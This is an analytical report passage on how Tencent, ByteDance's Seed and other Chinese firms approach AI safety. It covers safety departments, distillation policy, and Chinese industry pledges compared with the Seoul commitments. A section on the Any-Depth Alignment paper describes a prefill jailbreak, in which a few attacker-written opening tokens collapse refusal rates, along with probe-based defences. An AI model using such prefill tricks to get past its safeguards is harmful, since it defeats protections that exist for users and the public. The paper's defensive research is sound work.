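Tencent held back when chatbots first became popular. In March 2023, the month Baidu showed Ernie Bot, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said his company would "try to do it right rather than do it in a rush". *China's Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI* (Deng and Jiang) contrasted Pony Ma's measured approach with the speed of Baidu and Alibaba.

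Concern about harm was probably not the main reason for Tencent's delay, since Ma didn't cite it when he defended the delay in May 2023. He said that inventing the light bulb a month earlier hadn't mattered much in the Industrial Revolution, and that a solid base of algorithms, computing power, data and above all uses mattered more. His criticism that some companies were too hasty was mostly about good business. By January 2026 he was treating slowness as a fault. He told staff that AI was the only Tencent business currently worth heavy investment (Sun, 2026, *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield*), and Tencent set aside 1 billion yuan in cash gifts to attract people to Yuanbao.

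The second explanation is WeChat. Tencent's communication and social platforms have more than a billion users, and a faulty AI feature could leak private messages or annoy people who open the app dozens of times a day. Sun argues that this made Tencent afraid of radical changes. WeChat's response to a phone from ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE gives this some support. The phone's AI assistant could operate other apps directly, and WeChat quickly restricted it. An assistant that reads and sends messages is a real security risk, but it also threatens Tencent's hold on its users, so either motive could explain the restriction.

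WeChat can't fully explain Tencent's emphasis on responsibility, because Tencent could have experimented freely in Yuanbao, a separate app. Yuanbao was still far behind ByteDance's Doubao in mid-December 2025, with 20.8 million weekly users to Doubao's 155 million.

The remaining explanation is the late start, which has the best evidence because Ma has admitted it. He told staff in January 2026 that Tencent had been slow and that its AI infrastructure was a weak spot. At the shareholders' meeting in May, he said Tencent had thought a year earlier that it had boarded the ship, but then found that the ship leaked. Tencent was now standing on board but couldn't sit down yet, and he hoped the ship would go faster, according to an October report by DoNews (2026). Yao also said in June that Tencent had taken some detours with its models and products, though Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses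 lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, reports that Yao dismissed worries about the lag.

Some of the delay came from a bad forecast. In January 2024 Ma said he didn't expect a massive "AI-native application" within the next one or two years, according to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent chief says gaming business under threat, catching up in AI* (2024). Doubao reached 155 million weekly users just before the two years were up. The forecast also fit Tencent's habits. The investor Zhu Xiaohu says that for 20 years the company has let others spend money on experiments, waited until the market was clear, and then used its enormous audience to overtake them.

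"A long-term game" is also a convenient message for a company that started late, because being behind in 2026 matters less if the race is long. Yao's view of the future, like Wu's forecasts, suits what his company sells. Yao thinks Tencent's advantage is context, the information about users and businesses that its products can give to a model. A company with that advantage has little to gain from telling customers that one huge superintelligence will soon do everything.

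But the late start can't explain why Tencent talks about responsibility, because Ma's four questions and "Tech for Good" came before the chatbot race began. Tencent talks this way more because it is a messaging company with a huge audience and the government watches it closely. It probably also has some sincere concern, though for years there was little evidence that it had given anything up as a result.

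Hy4 is the first good evidence that it has. Removing hacking skills from a model probably makes it a bit worse at legitimate security work, which customers won't like. Tencent is planning a bigger model, and Yao expects AI to become dangerous in biology soon. If both happen, Tencent may have to choose between releasing its best model and keeping to its own threshold.

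## What does ByteDance's Seed aim at, and why did it create a safety department?

Seed, ByteDance's model-building unit, aims to develop general intelligence, and the company's leaders have given it time and computing power to do so. Seed describes its purpose without mentioning users, although ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has hundreds of millions of them. In October 2026 Seed also set up an AI safety department. Its main public argument was that safety determines whether a model can be widely used. This reason differs from fear of a catastrophe and would sometimes lead to different decisions.

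### Seed's aim in its own words

Seed says on its website that it is searching for new approaches to general intelligence and for the upper limits of intelligence, according to 杨. In a recruitment notice of 1 April, ByteDance Seed (2026) wrote that it did more than improve existing models and wanted to "advance the frontier of intelligence".

Seed's language-model team is bolder. In a list of research topics, it describes work on agents that is meant to produce a "Super Intelligence System" (in English in the Chinese text) and speed up science, the economy and daily life. Another topic is models that reason for longer, intended to solve complex problems that people can't yet solve. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has also talked about superintelligence, but he did so on stage in front of customers, while Seed did so on a page that mostly job applicants will read.

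The nearest thing to a definition of AGI is also in a job advert. ByteDance's *Research Scientist, Edge Research Project for General Intelligence* describes general intelligence models as having "human-like learning abilities, interaction capabilities, and tool-use proficiency", but doesn't specify how much of each is enough. The agents of 2026 already use tools and hold conversations, so what remains is presumably mostly human-like learning. Seed may not have settled on a definition itself. ByteDance's *Research Scientist* (2025), an October advert for a Seed role evaluating language models, asked applicants for a strong interest in "the conceptual development of AGI".

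None of these pages defines AGI or gives a date for it, and the missing definition is the bigger problem for safety. A company that defined AGI as matching people at most office jobs could attach a rule to that point, such as an outside review before it trained anything more capable. "The upper limits of intelligence" doesn't specify a level of capability at which such a rule could apply.

### Time and chips for research that might fail

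Seed launched a programme called Seed Edge on 23 January 2025, the same month that DeepSeek released R1. ByteDance Seed's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025) said the programme was for "long-term, uncertain and bold" research and promised dedicated computing resources to every selected project. It named five directions: reasoning, perception, models designed together with the chips they run on, new ways of learning, and the next thing to scale up. AI companies had first improved their models by training bigger ones on more data, then by letting them think longer about each question, and Edge researchers were to look for what came next.

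ByteDance Seed's *Seed Edge* promises researchers "no OKRs or semi-annual reviews" (OKRs are measurable goals that technology companies set for staff). Researchers who are reviewed every six months have a good reason to choose projects that will show results before the next review. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, contrasts Edge with ByteDance's earlier habit of developing models quickly with fewer resources, and reports that the founder, Zhang Yiming, personally talked to experts and encouraged work on basic questions.

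None of the five directions was about safety. Seed planned to use explainability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, but it aimed to find better ways of learning. "Alignment" came up once, as part of the standard training recipe that Edge hoped to replace with something more efficient.

Some of this research could make models harder to supervise. The programme's current topics include "intrinsic rewards" and online learning. A model with intrinsic rewards learns partly from something like curiosity, not only from the scores people give it. A model that learns online keeps changing after its release, which creates the same problem for testers as the self-learning models Eddie Wu described.

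Edge also lists looped language models among its achievements. These models run their computation through the same layers several times before producing the next word, so more of the reasoning happens in numbers that people can't simply read. Most reasoning models write out intermediate steps as text, which a supervisor can inspect, though it isn't always an accurate record of the reasoning. This isn't a reason for Seed to avoid the research, but a safety team ought to see it early.

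### Liang Rubo's priorities and Wu Yonghui's arrival

In February 2025 ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, admitted at an all-staff meeting that the company had missed opportunities in AI. He made pushing the boundaries of intelligence the goal, ahead of product figures such as Doubao's daily users, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head*.

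Users still mattered. Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development* lists three AI goals from the meeting: the limits of intelligence, new kinds of user interface, and stronger network effects. A product has network effects if each new user makes it more valuable to the others, so the third goal is a way of winning and keeping users.

Liang's order also made business sense. Doubao had the most daily users of any AI app in China by the end of 2024, but a much smaller company had just built a better language model, R1. An insider told a Chinese outlet that ByteDance's language model was merely average.

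Wu Yonghui joined at about this time to fix that. Wu had spent 17 years at Google and was a vice president there and one of the key researchers behind the Gemini models, according to The Information. The job is a senior one, since Wu reports to Liang, as the head of TikTok does. The accounts of Liang's speech and Wu's appointment don't mention safety.

### Why Zhang Yiming refused to catch up by distillation

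Zhang Yiming has made the costliest decision about how Seed pursues its aim, and it concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a company might ask a rival's model 100,000 mathematics questions and train its own model on the worked answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch.

Zhang told a Seed meeting in July 2026 that the team wouldn't rely on distillation, even if that meant temporarily falling behind, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026). The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* quotes him as saying that AI takes "long-termism and delayed gratification", rather than using other people's output to climb the rankings for a while.

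The rule predates the speech. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises an account by the technology journalist Luo Yihang, who spoke to unnamed people familiar with the discussions. By his account, ByteDance began checking how its staff used OpenAI's GPT models in April 2023, and the model team then banned GPT's output from its training data. Later the company sampled its own models' answers and measured how much they resembled GPT's, partly to catch data workers who had secretly used GPT to do their work.

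Seed's researchers asked for an exception at least three times, Luo reports:

- After R1 came out in January 2025, some of them wanted to add answers from leading American models to the training data.
- Around the end of 2025, American labs were installing Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies couldn't buy. More of Seed's researchers now argued that better data could make up for weaker chips.
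- After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026, they proposed a compromise. Seed would distil only open-weight models, which it could run on its own servers without breaking a rival's terms of service.

Management refused each time, and Zhang personally rejected the compromise. Seed then wrote an explicit rule against distilling open models, including K3, and added technical checks to catch violations. Its researchers may still distil ByteDance's own models.

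People close to ByteDance told The Information that one reason for the ban was the company's long trouble with the American government over TikTok. Luo's sources said that TikTok's future carried "almost zero" weight in the decision. Both accounts rest on unnamed insiders. The 2023 rule supports Luo's account, because it came before the American government took much interest in distillation.

The ban on open Chinese models also seems to support Luo, since using K3 would not break any American company's terms. But a White House official had accused Moonshot in July of improperly using an Anthropic model to train K3, so a company that distilled K3 could be accused of using Anthropic's model indirectly. The rule has been useful to ByteDance. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) notes that Anthropic has accused several other Chinese developers of distillation,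 but not ByteDance.

Zhang gave independence as his reason, not danger, but his decision could raise or lower risk. It slows Seed down for now. If Seed reaches the frontier, however, it can no longer count on dangerous abilities appearing in someone else's model first, as followers usually can.

Most encouragingly, ByteDance wrote a rule, tested whether people obeyed it, and kept it when its own researchers said it was making them lose the race. Seed could treat a safety rule the same way, such as one against releasing any model that gives real help with a biological weapon, even if it temporarily fell behind. Zhang has shown that he can hold his researchers to a rule like that, but he doesn't seem to have announced one.

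### What the safety department is supposed to do

On 13 October 2026 The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, reported an internal email announcing a new department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin leads it and reports to Wu Yonghui. The existing Responsible AI team is moving into the department along with some of the Chat team, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The email gives the department five kinds of work:

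- **Model specifications** are written rules for behaviour. One might cover what an agent should do if a web page tells it to ignore its user.
- **Safety evaluations** test whether a model follows those rules and whether it has dangerous abilities.
- **Alignment training** changes the model itself so that it behaves better.
- **Protective systems** sit around the model, for example as filters that block a harmful answer.
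- **Risk monitoring** looks for misuse and odd behaviour while people are using the model.

The email lists two priorities. The first is for agents to finish their tasks "within safety and authorization constraints", in Yicai Global's translation. For example, an agent given access to someone's calendar to plan a trip shouldn't also cancel their meetings. The second is the risk that an advanced model could help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These priorities make the department's job much broader than the content and compliance work that most Chinese safety rules focus on.

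A day later Seed advertised for ten researchers, based in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised them computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). In the post, Seed also mentioned safety training at several stages of a model's development, automated searches for vulnerabilities, test environments for agents, and tools to monitor and explain what a model does.

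The ten hires are few compared with the roughly 100 graduates and interns Seed set out to recruit for its foundation models in April, according to Huanqiu's *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (2026). The two figures are only partly comparable, because the ten are meant to be leading researchers and will join existing Seed staff. ByteDance hasn't disclosed how many staff are transferring.

The promise of computing power matters more than the headcount, but it is vague. Suppose that a model team has 200 people and 20,000 chips (both numbers are invented). Ten safety researchers would get 1,000 chips if "comparable" means the same number per person, and 20,000 if it means the same total. Giving them even 1,000 would be a real sacrifice for a company that can't buy the best American chips, so if Seed kept the promise, that would be good evidence that it is serious about safety.

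Because the department is inside Seed, its staff should be able to test models during training, when problems are easier to fix, and they won't have to ask another part of ByteDance for access. But Yan Lin reports to Wu, who is also responsible for making Seed's models more capable. If test results give reason to delay a release, Wu has to weigh the warning against Wu's own schedule, and ByteDance hasn't said which would take priority.

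The choice of staff is also slightly odd. TechNode reported that in an August reorganisation, Seed separated the team that trains its models for work and agent tasks from the one that trains them for consumer chat. Agents are among the new department's top priorities, but the reports mention transfers only from the chat side, so it will need a lot of help from the team that builds the agents.

ByteDance has another new department with "safety" in its name. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit formed in August under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. It sits beside Seed in the company's structure and mainly finds, generates and cleans training data. The two departments could still overlap. Wang's unit grew out of a global data team, and ByteDance's job advert *Model Safety Analyst* shows that a data team with a similar name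 was designing safety evaluations. It isn't clear who does that work now.

### Safety as a condition for selling models

Seed argues that as models become more capable and do more complicated jobs, safety and alignment become a core ability that determines whether a model can be used at scale, as well as a way to prevent risk.

This is easy to believe about agents. A company may put up with a chatbot that sometimes gives a bad answer, because an employee reads the answer before acting on it. But it won't give an agent access to its customer database if the agent sometimes deletes records. ByteDance has a lot of business to lose. Its cloud service, Volcano Engine, handled 49.2% of the model use on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025, according to figures Huanqiu quotes from the research firm IDC.

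An argument from catastrophe starts somewhere else. It holds that a sufficiently capable model could do enormous and perhaps irreversible harm, mostly to people who never bought anything from its developer. The two arguments often recommend the same work, but not always:

| Situation | To get models widely used | To avoid a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sometimes deletes a customer's files | Fix it before selling the agent | Fix it, and find out whether it could ignore more important limits |
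| A model gives real help with a bioweapon in one chat out of a billion | Hardly any customer would notice | Treat it as urgent, because one success could be enough |
| Only Seed's own researchers use a powerful new model | There are no customers to reassure yet | Test and contain it before giving it wide access |
| A filter blocks some students' chemistry questions | Loosen it, since refusals annoy people | Keep it if it also stops the worst requests |
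| A rival's less safe model sells well | Relax the rules to compete | Keep the rules and accept the loss |

The deployment argument has a practical advantage. Product managers who want to sell agents have a reason to cooperate with a safety team that makes agents sellable, and they may not listen to one that only brings them bad news. The argument's weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that it gives Seed no reason to make the model safer if customers are happy with an unsafe one.

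Seed doesn't rely on this argument alone. It says safety is "not only" risk prevention, which leaves room for risk prevention as a reason too. CBRN also fits poorly with a purely commercial motive, because very few customers choose a chatbot based on whether it would help a terrorist, though a regulator might ask about this. Only a month earlier, a new version of China's national framework had covered frontier risk, and 杨 wrote in a report on the department that agents escaping their limits had caused frequent cyberattacks and other incidents. Seed probably had several reasons and advertised the one that would persuade its own company.

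American labs also mix the two arguments, but they are blunter about the danger. OpenAI has a team called Preparedness, the word Seed also chose. In a job advert, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, OpenAI says that reducing frontier risks is "paramount" to its ability to keep deploying models safely, which is close to Seed's argument. But it also says the team must get ready for "extreme threats". Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team says in a recruitment post that it focuses on "risks of more severe harms from more advanced AI" than the rest of the company does. Seed's public statements name the weapons but don't describe what might happen if its work failed.

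### Is it the first such department in China?

The Paper reported that Seed was the first frontier AI lab in China to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. It argued that other Chinese labs had mostly put this work inside company-wide compliance systems. Most later reports repeat the claim and attribute it to The Paper. AsiaOne's own, more careful description is "a rare public disclosure" of a dedicated effort by a major Chinese developer.

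The claim is plausible if it is about departments. Alibaba's Qwen team has built safety filters, and Tencent has a security lab and a technical committee that reviews AI projects, but neither company has announced an alignment department inside its model lab. But a rival could have one without announcing it, and The Paper doesn't say how it checked.

Seed already had people working on alignment full-time before the October change. In 2024 ByteDance Seed listed a language-model researcher who focused on "super alignment", a term for keeping AI under control when it is more capable than the people supervising it. ByteDance's job ad *Model Red-teaming Analyst* called for awareness of the safety challenges of frontier systems, and its *Research Scientist* ad was for a post on the Responsible AI team, working on the safety of foundation models and agents. The October change brought at least some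 of this work together under one head with a direct line to Wu. This was a useful step, but it mainly raised the standing of existing work.

### Unlearning: a model that stops talking

ByteDance's researchers had also been publishing on safety for years. In October 2023 Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, asked how to make a model forget bad behaviour cheaply. (This is Yuanshun Yao of ByteDance, not Tencent's Yao Shunyu.)

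The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people write or rank good answers and the model learns to prefer them. It is expensive, partly because good answers take time to write. Examples of bad answers are easy to get, since users report them.

Their method runs ordinary training backwards. A model normally learns by adjusting its parameters, written θ, to reduce its error on example answers. Yao and colleagues raised the error on harmful answers instead, which makes those answers less likely:

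$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \lambda \nabla \ell$$

Here ℓ is the error on a harmful answer, ∇ℓ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and λ is the size of the step. After about 1,000 batches of training with this step alone, the model answered both harmful and harmless questions with nonsense. So the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers to normal questions. In one version they also trained the model to answer harmful questions with random, unrelated text.

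They tested the method on three small models, using 200 harmful questions from the training set and 200 that the models hadn't seen. The original Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 54% of the first group and 51.5% of the second. The rates fell to 2% and 1% with the penalty but no random text, and were 1% and 3% when the random text was included. In a comparison with RLHF, unlearning gave better alignment and took 2% of the computing time.

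However, the safe answers were mostly blank spaces or gibberish. The researchers acknowledged this and argued that a model can't learn what a good answer looks like from bad examples alone. The training also harmed normal answers. In the version with random text, a score for how closely Llama 2's ordinary answers matched the original model's fell from −0.42 to −1.32, although a separate quality score hardly changed. The work showed that developers could suppress unwanted behaviour in a small model with little computation, but the resulting model would not be good enough to sell.

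The researchers wrote that a user might get hundreds of good answers from a model and lose trust in it after a single bad one. This reads like an early version of Seed's 2026 argument. Their other uses for unlearning were removing copyrighted text and reducing false answers, and they suggested it for keeping up with changing content policies. So the work was mostly about content and compliance risk.

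### Any-Depth Alignment: a check in the middle of an answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more recent problem. Jiawei Zhang did the work at Seed, and Xiaojun Xu, who had co-written the unlearning paper, also worked on it.

Models learn to refuse at the start of an answer. If an attacker writes the first few words of the answer, as though the model had already agreed to help, the model tends to continue. The researchers found that 25 tokens of such text (perhaps 20 words) cut refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests from nearly 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

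The fix uses a hidden marker that appears wherever a chat model's turn begins. The model has learned to decide at that marker whether to refuse, so the researchers inserted it again in the middle of an answer. In the simpler version of the method, called "rethinking", the system pauses about every 100 tokens, inserts the marker in a copy of the conversation, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the real answer.

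The better version reads the model's internal numbers at the inserted marker, without the model having to write anything. It passes them to a linear probe, a very simple classifier that tells harmful conversations from harmless ones. The researchers trained a probe for each model on about 600,000 snapshots of conversations.

They then gave Google's Gemma 2 the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer and checked whether each method stopped the rest. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests:

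| Method | Harmful answers stopped |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 alone | 0–1.3% |
| Earlier training method ("deep alignment") | 47–61% |
| Rethinking | 79–94% |
| Meta's separate filter, Llama Guard 4 | 91–95% |
| IBM's separate filter, Granite Guardian | 96–99.6% |
| Linear probe | 99.7–100% |

The separate filters were already good, so the probe's main advantages are speed and fewer false alarms. A filter took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token answer, while the probe took about 25. On harmless questions containing alarming words, the probe wrongly stopped 0.4% of answers and IBM's filter stopped 8.6%. On Gemma 2, the probe also cut the success rate of four well-known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards from more than 50% to 2%.

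This work is useful for anyone running a chatbot. It suits Seed's deployment argument unusually well because it makes a model safer without making it slow or overcautious. It would do less against frontier risk. The probe picks up harm that the model already recognises, and the test requests were openly harmful. An agent can cause damage through a series of steps that each look harmless, and an attacker can split a question about a pathogen into harmless-looking parts. Zhang and colleagues suggest running the check before each action an agent takes, but leave that for future research.

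The researchers acknowledge that users of an open model could switch the check off. The tests covered models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, but not Doubao, and the paper doesn't show that ByteDance uses the method in any product.

### What has happened since October

In mid-November ByteDance Seed was still inviting ten top researchers, on its careers page, to help it advance "model capabilities and safety in tandem". That it was still recruiting isn't a bad sign, because a month is a short time to hire senior scientists. ByteDance doesn't seem to have announced any of the new hires, a written framework from the department, or results from an outside tester.

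So far, the department has a head, a reporting line and some transferred staff, and Seed has only promised the rest of the plan. Seed could most easily publish the model specifications, because it has to write them anyway. People would learn more from outside testing, if the testers could choose their own questions and publish a bad result. The promise of computing power is the hardest to check, because only people inside Seed can see who gets the chips.

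## What have the companies promised in writing?

Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have all signed joint safety pledges with other Chinese companies. The broadest dates from December 2024, and its signers promise to test their models, protect data and put somebody in charge of safety. They don't promise to hold back a model that turns out to be too dangerous, which was the central promise of the international commitments that other AI companies made in Seoul the same year. None of the four seems to have joined the Seoul commitments.

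### The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

China's AI Industry Alliance is a consortium guided by the industry ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, drafted the alliance's AI Safety Commitments. All four companies are among the first 17 signers listed in the English text (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024). ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, but the models Volcano Engine sells are trained by Seed, ByteDance's model team. It isn't obvious that the promises about development bind Seed, though ByteDance would probably say they do.

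There are six commitments:

1. **Organisation:** name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take appropriate measures when releasing open models.
2. **Testing:** have experts red-team each model before releasing or updating it.
3. **Data:** watch for training data that somebody has planted to corrupt a model, and encrypt and restrict access to business data.
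4. **Infrastructure:** test computer systems for security holes and prepare for incidents.
5. **Transparency:** publish what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits are, and tell the public about potential risks.
6. **Research:** study the risks of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings.

The third and fourth commitments mostly cover ordinary computer security. The second matters more for frontier risk, but the fields it lists for testing are industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could test its model in all five without ever asking it about pathogens.

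The wording also makes the promises hard to break. The fifth commitment lets companies disclose risks in "model documentation, service agreements, or others", so a sentence in the licence might be enough. Baidu's announcement of Ernie 5.5 Flash Base had no section on safety, which looks like a breach but may not be one. Alibaba promised to red-team Qwen3.8-Max before releasing the version that had helped to train itself. It may well have done so, but the commitment doesn't require it to publish the results.

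### How much follow-up has there been?

According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), 22 companies had signed by January 2026, and 18 disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the six commitments. CAICT has a website for the disclosures. This is more follow-up than many voluntary pledges get, but the companies are reporting on themselves, and a disclosure can show that a company has a safety team without showing whether the team has ever stopped anything.

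CAICT acknowledges that developers find abstract principles hard to turn into practice. It adds that AI safety at large companies usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the technical, legal and compliance staff in other departments. All four companies are the kind of large company CAICT means.

In a passage on how companies should set risk thresholds, CAICT's report cites Alibaba for its compliance requirements on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risk, it cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties a model's release to its level of risk. This suggests that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had not published a similar framework by then, since all three helped with the report and CAICT would have had good reason to mention one.

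State backing gives the commitments some weight that their text lacks. The alliance had drafted an earlier pledge in May 2019 (New America, *Translation*, 2019). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the alliance's recommendations from that period became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies therefore have reason to treat a pledge as an early draft of a regulation. State backing also makes signing weak evidence of conviction, since few large Chinese companies would want to refuse a request from an institute under the industry ministry.

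### The misuse clause added in July 2025

CAICT and several research institutions announced an expanded version in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The text, which 安全内参 (2025) republished, has a seventh commitment on international cooperation. Signers now promise in the sixth commitment to assess how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. This comes closer to addressing frontier risk than anything in the 2024 version, though it doesn't name specific dangers such as biological weapons.

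The revision also dropped the 2024 phrase about "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the only direct reference to AI that people can't control. This may have been an editing accident, because the new heading still covers safety risks in frontier fields generally, but it is an odd omission from a revision meant to strengthen the section on frontier risk.

It isn't clear that the new clause binds any of the four. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) noted in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek and other important companies were missing from this second round. A reader replied under the article that this was misleading because the new text was a plan for future work, which companies hadn't yet been asked to sign. The text partly supports the reader. It was issued in the name of the members of China's AI safety network, a coalition of research institutions, and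 CAICT said it would work with "signing companies" to put it into practice.

### The agent convention of November 2026

The newest pledge is the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which twenty organisations issued on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. All four companies are founders. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Douyin (ByteDance's Chinese video business). 东方财富网's *《智能体发展自律公约》乌镇发布，深演智能成为发起单位* (2026) adds Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business.

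The convention carries out an instruction to strengthen industry self-discipline, which regulators included in their May guidance on agents, 财经网 reports. The term "self-discipline" therefore slightly overstates how voluntary the convention is. In July the internet regulator also proposed an international initiative on connecting agents, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026).

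Much of the convention is about building a market. The signers want to develop common ways for agents to register, find each other, exchange requests and measure the resources they use. They also promise showcase projects in industry and cheap tools for building agents, according to 每日经济新闻's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共建智能体互联基础设施 加速智能体赋能千行百业* (2026). This would help the four companies, which sell the models and cloud services that agents run on.

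The safety terms are more specific than those of 2024. As 崔爽 (2026), in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, reports, the signers promise to:

- assess risks in advance and monitor agents while they work
- control agents' behaviour and cut them off when something goes wrong
- try to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources
- share information about risks and respond to them jointly

The aim is to stop agents from exceeding their permissions, leaking private data or even going out of control, so loss of control is covered again, at least for agents. The cut-off is the most useful of these measures, and an outsider could test it by giving an agent a long task, telling it to stop halfway and checking whether it does. But the published accounts don't specify how quickly an agent must stop or who decides whether its behaviour is abnormal.

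The commercial and safety terms partly support each other. Registering every agent's identity makes it easier to send an agent work and to find out which one deleted a file. But connecting agents also creates new ways to fail. If a travel agent passes a slightly wrong instruction to a payment agent, the user can end up with the wrong ticket even though both agents worked as designed. An article that DoNews reposted argues that companies need to test whole chains of agents together, because a chain can fail even when each part works properly.

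Companies may also disagree about what counts as a safety measure. WeChat's restriction of ByteDance's phone assistant served Tencent's business as well as its users' security. Both companies have now promised to lower the barriers between agents, but in an "orderly" way, through equal negotiation and with respect for each side's legitimate interests, so Tencent could keep its restriction and reasonably claim to be following the convention.

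Most of this is still about the future. Ao Li, CAICT's vice-president, told 崔爽 that connecting agents across companies and platforms was still in technical trials. The founders say they will accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but the convention isn't binding. China's payments association went further in August, in a pledge drawn up under the central bank's guidance. According to 新华网, the association's members are supposed to notify it before they let agents start payments on their own, evaluate the technology's safety, and have a way to reverse course. Notification is weaker than approval, but it does at least add a step before launch.

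Tencent and Baidu joined 29 other companies in July in signing a pledge on AI agents and personal data, according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026).

### The visits to Alibaba and Baidu

In 2026 the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, the organisation behind the Wuzhen summit, visited several member companies to see how they manage AI risk. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and three security companies among them, but not Tencent or ByteDance.

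The article is openly hostile to the Chinese government, so its facts need to be separated from its loaded language. The visitors looked at how the companies identify risks and organise their governance. They reported that the companies had safety procedures from training to release, including internal evaluations, red-teaming and content filters. The committee plans to use what it learned to draft an international guide to managing AI risk.

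ChinaTechNews calls this a "sweeping inspection" but mentions no faults, penalties or test results, so it sounds more like a survey of good practice. The visitors weren't independent either, since Alibaba and Tencent helped set up the organisation in 2022, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The visits are modest evidence that Alibaba and Baidu have safety procedures, but they show almost nothing about how well those procedures work.

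### What the Seoul commitments add

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Signers promise to publish a safety framework that explains when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". In extreme cases, they promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risk below that point, according to MLex (2025).

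The Chinese commitments borrow a good deal from the Seoul commitments, sometimes word for word, but leave out the red lines. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The Chinese text covers some topics more fully than the Seoul text, especially data, infrastructure and open models.

Suppose Tencent's next model gives real help with growing a dangerous virus, and no safeguard reliably prevents it. If Tencent had signed the Seoul commitments, it would have promised to state a limit on such help in advance and not to release a model that exceeded it. The Chinese commitments require Tencent to test the model, manage the risks it finds and tell the public about them, but it could argue that it had done all three and still release the model. Neither an unpublished "baseline" nor Tencent's unpublished red lines would do much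 to prevent that.

| Pledge | Which of the four signed | Main requirements | Who checks | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | All four | Safety team, tests before release, data security, disclosure, research | Companies report on themselves through CAICT | No stated penalty |
| Expanded Chinese framework, July 2025 | No company named | The same, plus work on misuse and international cooperation | CAICT plans disclosures and tests | No stated penalty |
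| Agent convention, November 2026 | All four | Monitoring and cut-offs for agents; common technical standards | Industry bodies and the public | Not binding |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Apparently none | Published risk thresholds, and no release above them | Anyone who reads the frameworks | Voluntary |

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. More had joined by February 2025, including MiniMax, and CAICT counted 20 signers worldwide by September 2025. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in both Zhipu and MiniMax but haven't signed themselves. This may not be because they are reluctant to discuss frontier risk. Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that their absence didn't necessarily mean they weren't interested.

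Signing the commitments wouldn't have guaranteed much. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that compliance was uneven worldwide and that no Chinese signer had fulfilled the commitments. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that some signers had published a framework without making clear how far they followed it. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, and the government replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

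None of the four seems to have published a framework with thresholds since. Tencent comes closest, because its statement about Hy4 implied that it has thresholds for biology. ByteDance's new department is supposed to write model specifications, but these needn't include a point at which Seed would refuse to release a model. Any of the four could adapt the detailed framework for monitoring and managing frontier risks that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025.

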